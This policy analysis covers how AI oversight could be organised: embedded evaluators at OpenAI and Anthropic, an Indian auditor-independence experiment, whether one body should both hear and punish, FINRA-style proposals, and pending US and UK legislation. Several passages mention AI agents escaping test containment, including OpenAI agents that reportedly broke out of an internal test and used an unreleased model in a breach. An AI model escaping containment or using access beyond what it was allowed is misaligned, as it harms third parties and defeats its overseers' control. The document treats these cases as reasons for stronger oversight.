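Several researchers say OpenAI has given its evaluators much less than Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to abandon it quietly.

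Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve each member of an evaluator's team. It also notes that OpenAI, in its announcement, described METR's assessment as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but the article relies largely on published terms.

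OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

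The critics are right about the promise. An employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues and could not read internal messages would struggle to do the job. The lack of standards is a poor excuse, since Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked its programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, so OpenAI may well be keeping the weaker of its two promises.

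But OpenAI's programme could find important problems. METR will examine a training run, which release-stage tests don't cover, and Apollo's four claims are specific enough for evidence to contradict them. OpenAI also chose capable organisations. Mowshowitz, who thinks the terms fall short, was glad that the assessments were happening at all.

### An experiment on who chooses the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators. Another experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator gives good evidence of how much it can matter who chooses the evaluator. Large polluting plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each hired and paid its own auditor.

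Duflo and Greenstone, with Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, tested a different system and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half continued to hire their own auditors. At the others, the economists made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
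- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, plants hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful when the plant had not chosen them, so their incentives mattered more than their honesty or skill.

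Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation among plants. The dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator, made the largest cuts.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. Paying auditors from a central fund while still letting plants choose them might have achieved much less. AI evaluations are also harder to check than smoke measurements. An engineer can check a reading by measuring the chimney again, but two competent evaluators could search the same training records and find different problems. An evaluator who wanted to please a company could therefore look where problems were unlikely, without having to lie.

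Accenture's work for Anthropic is the closest of these arrangements to Gujarat's old system. Anthropic named the consulting company as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture's staff may do honest work, but if they embarrass Anthropic, Accenture could lose other business with it as well as the evaluation contract.

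Nonprofits with their own money are less exposed to this pressure. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But a nonprofit that studies frontier models still needs developers to give it access, and METR now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A harsh report on one company might make the other more cautious about renewing its agreement.

### What a public institute could add

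An AI safety institute could choose the evaluators, which is the clearest lesson from Gujarat. It could keep a list of qualified organisations, exclude any that do other business with the company, and pay the rest from a fund that all developers pay into. The revised FRONTIER Act, an American bill, would have the government assign evaluators. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can do this work. If METR, Apollo and Transluce were the only candidates, a developer could guess who might come next and try to stay on good terms with all three.

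The institute would still be useful with so few evaluators. It could rotate them between companies and ask a second team to repeat part of an assessment, as the engineers did in Gujarat. It could also pay to train new teams. Placing six people at each of the seven leading developers would require 42 evaluators, in addition to those needed to test new models before release.

An institute could also set a minimum level of access for evaluators. Each evaluator now negotiates separately with a company that knows far more than it does, and an evaluator that asks for too much could lose the work to a less demanding one. A standard contract would remove that pressure. It could give evaluators the right to speak to any employee in private, protect employees who answer, and prevent the company from ending an assessment to stop a report. An institute without legal powers could only recommend these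 terms, but companies would then find it harder to claim that no standard exists.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes principles for reporting evaluation results that would apply to developers, private evaluators and government agencies. Common reporting rules would help readers compare METR's work at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, but would not give METR or Apollo more access.

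An institute's most distinctive contribution might be to receive findings that evaluators cannot publish. Officials who had the full 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring could have judged whether the public summary was fair and checked the fixes that METR and Redwood had not verified. They could also have warned other developers with similar systems. If its contract allowed, Apollo could tell the institute what it had heard about the engineer and the ignored alarm, even if OpenAI refused to confirm it.

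Developers might restrict evaluators' access if they thought a prosecutor could obtain the institute's copy of confidential findings. The contract should therefore specify what the institute may do with those findings and when it must warn the people at risk.

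## Whether one body should hold every role

Suppose an AI safety institute that can fine developers for poor containment also invites them to a closed meeting about agents that escape their tests. An engineer says her team discovered that a test environment had a route to the internet and stopped an escape with minutes to spare. Nobody outside her company had known about it, and the institute could now use her account as evidence for a fine.

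If the institute fines her company, engineers will probably say much less at the next meeting. If it does nothing, it ignores a breach it has a duty to pursue.

In Washington, the roles of receiving incident reports and investigating companies already partly overlap. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump's AI task force has told developers to report incidents and warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If one of those companies reports an escape to the task force, it may also be informing the head of the agency investigating it.

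### The argument for separate bodies

People who want to separate the roles can argue as follows:

1. Developers know about near misses that outsiders could not easily find.
2. They will describe these freely only if they do not expect punishment for it.
3. A body that can punish cannot make a promise of safety that developers will believe.
4. A body that wants to hear about near misses should therefore have no power to punish.

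Developers almost certainly know most about their own near misses. An inspector could find some of them in the logs, but OpenAI had billions of runs to review.

Fear of punishment can discourage reporting, but it doesn't always prevent it. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes until the FAA handed its reporting programme to NASA. However, a developer may disclose an escape because it expects the victim to do so first, and a law can require a report from an unwilling company. It is much harder to require the useful details, such as an alarm that staff had learned to ignore, and a company that fears a fine will probably include fewer of them.

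The weakest claim is that a body with enforcement powers cannot believably promise not to use what developers tell it. Before a meeting, the institute has good reason to make that promise because it wants developers to be candid. Afterwards it has the information, and a legislator may ask why it did not penalise a careless company. Developers can foresee that pressure, so they may doubt the promise even if the officials making it are sincere.

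Yet the FAA makes a promise of this kind in its Aviation Safety Action Program. Airline employees report their own mistakes to a committee with members from the FAA, the airline and usually the employees' union. If the committee accepts a report, it agrees on a remedy such as retraining, and the FAA does not fine the employee or suspend their licence. The programme excludes crimes and deliberate disregard for safety. Employees can trust it even though the regulator sits on the committee, because the terms are in writing and the FAA would lose a steady supply of reports if it broke them. The programme for American Airlines' pilots lapsed in 2008, but the dispute was over discipline by the airline, not by the FAA.

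Separating the roles may also protect developers less than it seems to, because removing an institute's power to fine them does not stop other authorities from acting against them. When California's attorney general announced his lawsuit, he cited the number of incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to investigators. If an institute without powers had collected the same information, he could have tried to obtain it from the institute.

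### The argument for one body

Splitting the roles between bodies loses information. If the engineer speaks only to an institute without powers, the inspectors at another agency will not hear about the route to the internet. They might spend the month inspecting a company with better controls instead.

Separate bodies also ask for the same things. By November 2026, OpenAI had faced questions about its agents from the European Commission, California's attorney general and an Australian parliamentary inquiry. Each had good reason to ask, but the people trying to fix the problem probably had to do much of the work of answering.

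A more serious drawback of dividing the roles is that a problem may go unaddressed because each body assumes another is handling it. When OpenAI finally warned Australia about the Medicare breach, it contacted the agency that ran the portal, and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days later. One body responsible for the whole problem could still miss a warning, but it could not assume that another agency was dealing with the matter.

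*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how reporting and inspection could work together. The government would set safety standards, test models and examine developers' practices, and only the government could impose penalties. Developers would have to report incidents promptly, and a report could trigger an extra examination. The government could put testing and examination in one body or spread them across agencies.

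A company lawyer would see that link as a reason to report as little as possible. But ARI's plan depends less on developers' candour than a meeting does, because it includes a dedicated team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. An authority that can find out more for itself loses less when developers stop volunteering information.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls on Congress to go further and create one expert agency for safety testing, competition and data protection. Such an agency would leave fewer regulatory gaps, but it would also have many more reasons to investigate AI companies, which could discourage their engineers from speaking freely to it.

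### How nuclear power separated promotion from regulation

The best-known American split of this kind separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and make sure the plants were safe. In public hearings that began in 1972, experts from its own staff and laboratories doubted that the emergency cooling systems would work as claimed. Critics said the commission could not judge such doubts fairly while promoting the industry.

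Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new body, the NRC, and research and development to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it did not make the regulator good at learning from near misses. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. The NRC learned of the event but did not make sure that operators of similar plants understood it. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

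The Atomic Energy Commission's example is a warning about CAISI in particular, because CAISI leads tests of American models and also defends American interests against foreign regulation. These two roles would conflict even if CAISI never gained the power to fine anyone.

### An investigator that can criticise the regulator

Aviation separated accident investigation from regulation for another reason: the regulator may have helped cause the accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began work in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA. In 1974, Congress passed a law making the board fully independent.

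The NTSB can demand records and testimony, and it publishes its view of what caused an accident. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts to help its investigators, but may not send their lawyers or insurers. Courts may not admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use much of the factual material. The NTSB cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must reply to those addressed to it.

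A near miss in 1972 showed the weakness of relying on recommendations. The rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open in flight over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA let the manufacturer handle the matter through voluntary notices to airlines instead of ordering repairs. In March 1974, the same type of door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and the crash killed all 346 people on board.

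An AI investigator with the NTSB's powers could have examined the Hugging Face attack without accepting OpenAI's limits on what to assess, and could have asked why Australia's government did not detect the Medicare breach. But its independence from the regulator would not by itself solve the engineer's problem, because the regulator could still punish what an investigation uncovered.

### Laws that protect a report from its reader

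A legislature can instead control what officials and courts may do with a report. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals send their analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations. Courts cannot normally order anyone to hand over these analyses, and patients' lawyers cannot use them in a malpractice suit. The health department oversees the scheme and can also penalise hospitals through Medicare, the public insurance programme. To keep the roles apart, the department's rules bar a body that regulates hospitals from serving as a patient safety organisation.

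The privilege protects the analysis but not the underlying facts, so a patient's lawyer can still obtain the medical record. An AI law could similarly let inspectors read an agent's logs while protecting the engineer's explanation of what went wrong.

Hospitals have tried to use the federal privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required. The supreme courts of Kentucky in 2014 and Florida in 2017 rejected these attempts. Otherwise, hospitals could have hidden a compulsory report by filing it with their privileged records. An AI law would need to exclude compulsory reports from the privilege or give them more limited protection.

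Congress gave companies limited protection for what they report under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Companies that the act covers must report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Governments generally may not punish a company using information they obtained *solely* from its report. If a company does not report, the agency can demand the information by subpoena and may pass the answers to regulators or prosecutors, so staying silent is riskier than reporting.

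The engineer's company would probably accept those terms. The institute could use her account to warn others, but it would need independent evidence, such as logs from a routine inspection, to fine her company. Lawyers would argue about whether the inspectors knew where to look only because she had spoken. A sensible law would let inspectors investigate a danger immediately and restrict only the penalty.

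### The model of FINRA

The main American proposals of summer 2026 would have combined several roles in a private body under government supervision. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates the firms that trade shares and bonds for customers.

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) explains how FINRA works. Brokerage firms must join, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud and record-keeping, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Minor rule changes take effect immediately, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Major changes often take a few months. A firm can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal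 court.

FINRA's history shows why combining roles can be risky. Its predecessor owned the Nasdaq stock market and was also supposed to police the dealers on it. In 1994, evidence emerged that dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept customers' trading costs higher. The predecessor later moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary, and the SEC required more public representation on governing boards.

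### What Google, Hassabis and Thomas proposed

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The FARO would set safety standards and oversee yearly audits of whether developers follow their own published safety rules. Auditors would read a predefined set of documents, developers could address problems before the report was final, and the FARO would receive the report in confidence. Developers could easily accept an audit on these terms, but an auditor who sees only predefined documents would be unlikely to find a flaw like the one METR found in Anthropic's monitoring.

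In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed a standards body that would test the models themselves. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money and wanted most board members to be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

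Other chief executives wanted different arrangements. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. Sam Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States.

Thomas (2026) makes the most detailed case for a private body in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, published by Lawfare. He accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, such as industry funding and the freedom to pay engineers about $1 million a year, but argues that it has never done so and has repeatedly set up private bodies with those features. Under his proposal, the supervising agency could demand a new rule by a deadline and write the rule itself if the private body did not respond adequately.

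Thomas would separate the staff who design tests from those who enforce the rules. CAISI's evaluators would form the core of the supervising agency, while its standards and international work would stay at NIST. To limit the industry's influence, independent board members would outnumber those elected by developers. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, so that the industry respects whoever is chosen.

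Thomas also wants safety officers from each developer to form a committee that could raise new risks directly with the board. This raises the same problem as the engineer at the meeting, because the board would also hear appeals in enforcement cases. He favours settlements that fix the fault over punishment, which would help, but he proposes no rule against using a safety officer's warning as evidence.

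### Critics of a single private body

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy specialists, accept that a body like FINRA could work, but not if industry controls the money behind its standards. Their article for the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would be a major target for spies.

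They would separate three functions from the start. Only funders outside the AI industry would pay for writing the safety specifications, while developers would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations, under agreements that tied funding to access so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Nguyen and colleagues add that industry cannot supply "its own neutral convener". This design handles conflicts of interest well, but it leaves largely open who would penalise a developer that failed.

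The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that putting every function in one private organisation "would be a mistake". Its main evidence is the history of self-regulation in finance. From 1934, stock exchanges largely governed themselves while the SEC kept its powers in reserve. The exchanges performed badly enough that Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975, and private bodies gradually came to work much like government agencies. An AI body that could keep a product off the market would attract the same demands for control, and would then lose the speed that had justified making it private.

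Cato would create several smaller bodies, each answering to an agency that already knows the subject, such as the health department for biological risks. CAISI would set a common minimum for their tests. Private bodies could do research, testing and auditing, but a federal agency would make any decision to compel disclosure, impose a penalty or suspend a release, or would promptly review it before it took effect.

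Dividing roles by how coercive they are is a good rule, and it fits the engineer's case because the people who hear her would not be able to fine her company. Dividing them by subject is less convincing. The Hugging Face attack was a hacking incident that began with a failure to contain agents during testing, so a cybersecurity body and a loss-of-control body might each have left it to the other.

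### How far the White House took the idea

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, says the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan in July. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft executive order then circulated inside the administration but had stalled by late August.

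Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk had told Trump they objected to the body. They worried about who would run it and thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk had praised Hassabis's proposal in July. Trump did not agree to set up the body, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

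The administration turned to the voluntary White House Accord instead. On 3 December, members of the task force met the six signatories to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and a committee of each board should have met to review compliance.

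A company will therefore hire its own auditor and review its own compliance through its board. This gives companies more control than FINRA's members have, and no agency like the SEC can overrule them. The idea of a FINRA for AI could still return. Bessent sits on the task force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), and its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in early 2027.

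### Four workable arrangements

A government could divide the roles in several ways. The engineer's near miss is a useful test of each.

| Arrangement | Who hears about the near miss? | Who can inspect and punish? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute and separate regulator | The institute, which also tests models and convenes developers | The regulator, which receives compulsory reports | The regulator may not learn of a danger that the institute knows about |
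| One authority with protected reports | A reporting team inside the authority | The authority's inspectors, who need other evidence to impose a penalty | Developers may not trust the protection, and lawyers will dispute what it covers |
| Regulator and independent investigator | The investigator, which can demand evidence | The regulator | The regulator can reject the investigator's recommendations |
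| Industry body under federal supervision | The industry body | The industry body, with appeals to its supervisor | The body depends on the industry it polices and can punish what members tell it |

Britain could most easily adopt the first arrangement, because UK AISI already tests models and developers trust it. Britain would need a new regulator and a rule requiring the institute, in urgent cases, to tell the regulator about a danger to outsiders, even if it withholds the company's name.

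The European Union is closer to having one authority. The AI Office already receives incident reports and talks to developers, and the Commission can fine them. Protecting voluntary reports of near misses would be simpler than creating another institution, and the Commission could still punish a developer that concealed a serious incident.

A government could add an independent investigator to any of the other arrangements. The investigator would need only a small permanent staff if it took on a few serious cases a year, including near misses that could have caused great harm. The regulator should have to respond publicly to each of the investigator's recommendations by a deadline, so that it could not quietly settle for a voluntary fix as the FAA did with the DC-10's door.

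## How an oversight body gets its authority

A minister can open an AI safety institute with an announcement, but normally only a legislature can give it the power to demand a company's records or fine the company for refusing. Whether a minister or a legislature sets up the institute also affects how easily a later government can close it or cut off its funding.

### Four sources of authority

An executive decision can set up a body more quickly than any other method, but it is also the easiest to reverse. The British government founded UK AISI with a policy paper, and ministers have since renamed it and moved it to another department without needing a vote in Parliament.

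CAISI has faced more disruption, none of which required a change in the law. A new commerce secretary changed its name and purpose in 2025. In April 2026 the White House removed its newly chosen head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

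A government can also obtain rights by contract. A contract could give an institute access to a developer's new models for five years, and a court could award damages if the developer broke the contract. The memoranda that developers have signed with the British and American institutes are weaker, because neither side can sue. Any contract binds only the companies that sign it. Governments have most leverage as customers, since a defence ministry could refuse to buy models from a developer that kept testers out. A developer that sells little to governments could ignore that pressure.

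A statute lasts longer because a majority of legislators has to vote to repeal it. It can also bind companies that would never have signed a contract, and give the oversight body a source of income. The American nuclear regulator, for instance, collects most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates.

A statute does not guarantee money. When Congress "authorises" $20 million a year for a body, it permits spending up to that amount, but the body receives nothing until a separate appropriations law provides the money.

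States can also create a body by treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency has existed since 1957, its member states pay for it, and its inspectors visit nuclear sites under agreements with individual countries. But a state can withdraw its consent. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced days later that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

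No treaty body inspects AI developers. The British and American institutes have a memorandum on testing models and sharing research, but the White House still reportedly asked developers to withhold models from Britain.

### Where the existing bodies stand

| Body | Founding text | Who can close or change it | Money | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Government policy paper, November 2023 | Ministers | Government department's budget | None |
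| CAISI | Commerce Department announcement, November 2023 | The commerce secretary or the president | Up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026, plus a loan | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission decision, January 2024; powers from the AI Act | The Commission can reorganise it, but only EU legislators can remove the powers | EU budget | Information, access to models and, through the Commission, fines |
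| South Korea's institute | Opened in November 2024; Article 12 of the AI Basic Act now provides for it | The science minister, within the Act | Government funding | None of its own; the ministry can investigate and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan's institute | Government decision; opened in February 2024 | The government | Budget of the public agency that houses it | None; a 2025 law lets the government investigate and give advice, without penalties |
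| California's Office of Emergency Services | State emergency law; SB 53 added its AI duties | The state legislature | State budget | Developers must report to it; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |

The Commission decision that founded the EU AI Office gave it staff and tasks, but its authority over developers comes from a statute, the AI Act. The Act depends on treaties between the member states, so the office is as durable as an international agreement but can also give orders directly to companies.

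South Korea also has a statute, but Article 12 allows the minister to operate a safety institute without requiring it. A future minister could let the institute decline without repealing anything. The fines are so small that they would have little effect on a frontier developer.

The two institutes without powers have very different budgets. Britain spends about eight times as much on UK AISI as Congress allocates to CAISI, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Transformer puts the ratio at almost six because it counts a loan that brings CAISI's funding this year to about $15 million. Both ratios imply a UK AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

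UK AISI also has more influence than its legal position alone would give it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. An expert with access to the prime minister may be heard without a statute, but that kind of authority depends on who holds each job and could disappear after an election.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

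In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to revoke access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive was an export control, which lets a government stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners. Export controls are compulsory, unlike the reviews under that month's executive order.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and employs some of the government's strongest AI specialists, yet Transformer reports that it was only peripherally involved in the decision. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

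Senior political figures mattered more. According to a Politico report that Transformer cites, those who weighed in on the White House's first response to Mythos included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and several White House aides. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also had a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

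The restriction may still have been justified. Officials may have had intelligence that CAISI lacked, and politicians rather than engineers should decide which risks a country accepts. But outsiders cannot tell whether the decision followed CAISI's findings, contradicted them or ignored them. Anthropic could not easily learn what it had to fix, and other developers could not learn what would get their models restricted.

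American drug regulators handled a similar conflict more openly. In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that girls of any age could safely buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. The FDA's commissioner published the agency's conclusion the same day, so the public could see that a politician had overruled the scientists. In 2013 a federal judge found that Sebelius's decision had been political and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the government to lift the restriction.

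Anthropic would have found it harder to bring such a case. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on how agencies must act and how courts review them. CAISI also had no legal duty to publish an assessment that a judge could compare with the decision.

A law could leave the final decision with the commerce secretary but require a written assessment from CAISI first. The secretary would have to publish a summary of the assessment, without dangerous details, and explain any departure from its advice. In an emergency, the explanation could come a few days after the order.

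### What the bills in Congress would change

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

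The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Department of War. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, so CAISI faces a conflict like the one that ended the Atomic Energy Commission.

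Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, written with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would put duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the largest would have to do the most. The duties include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reporting, according to the sponsors' summary relayed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model, or its internal use, if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

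As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in some of the same areas, including audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of 19 November would instead let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

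Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would not have covered that breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and used an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and covers only systems offered to third parties.

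The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed reviewer would approve models by default.

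| Bill | Functions | Powers, and who would hold them | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Makes CAISI permanent; studies its future location | CAISI gains no power to compel developers | House Science Committee approved it in June |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Risk plans, audits, incident reports and assessments | Commerce secretary: emergency suspension or restriction of a model | Introduced on 23 July; 11 co-sponsors by mid-November |
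| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Wider incident reporting; disclosure and audits for AI that builds AI | Federal minimum; states could enforce stricter laws | Trahan published a summary on 19 November, without full text |
| SAFE AI Act, as Senator Mark Warner outlined it | Process led by NIST for testing and verifying models | Ban on software meant to bypass safety controls | Part of a policy framework published in July |
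| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut down their systems, and report incidents within 15 days | Homeland Security Department: orders to slow or shut down a system; fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Introduced on 23 July; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
| American AI Security Act | Review before release for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers | NSA: 30-day review, extendable by 30 days, with recommendations that developers must generally follow | Introduced on 10 November; in two House committees |

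These bills would give the powers to stop a model to the commerce secretary, the Homeland Security Department and the NSA, not to CAISI. Congress could therefore pass several of them and leave CAISI where it was in June, testing a model while others decided what to do about it. The kill-switch bill would require Homeland Security to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, so it might consider CAISI's findings if the commerce secretary chose to pass them on.

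The bills also overlap. If all of them became law, a developer with a dangerous model might have to report an escape to two departments and submit the model to a third agency. Two cabinet secretaries could order the developer to stop, and each might wait for the other to act.

Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a strong law needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several areas but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

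### The House of Commons committee's proposals

Britain has had a similar debate but fewer bills. In October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then questioned representatives of both companies, as well as Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) says UK AISI and senior officials also gave evidence.

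The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It praised UK AISI's work as "invaluable" but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a developer disagree about safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British arrangements:

1. No definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
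2. No legal power to obtain access to models.
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims.
4. Too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies.
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory incident reporting.
7. No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
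9. Inadequate liability and compensation.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee wants the government to bring in an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules.

Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and let independent evaluators examine the systems properly. A significant change to a system would trigger a new assessment. Reporting would cover incidents and also near misses, which neither California nor New York generally requires developers to report. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes proposed powers for the regulator to pause high-risk training and testing, delay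 or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

The power to pause training covers the period when the 2026 escapes happened, but it may be the hardest power to use. The committee notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond Britain's legal reach. Like the European Commission, a British regulator could keep a product off its own market but could not easily halt a training run in an American data centre. It might have more success with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

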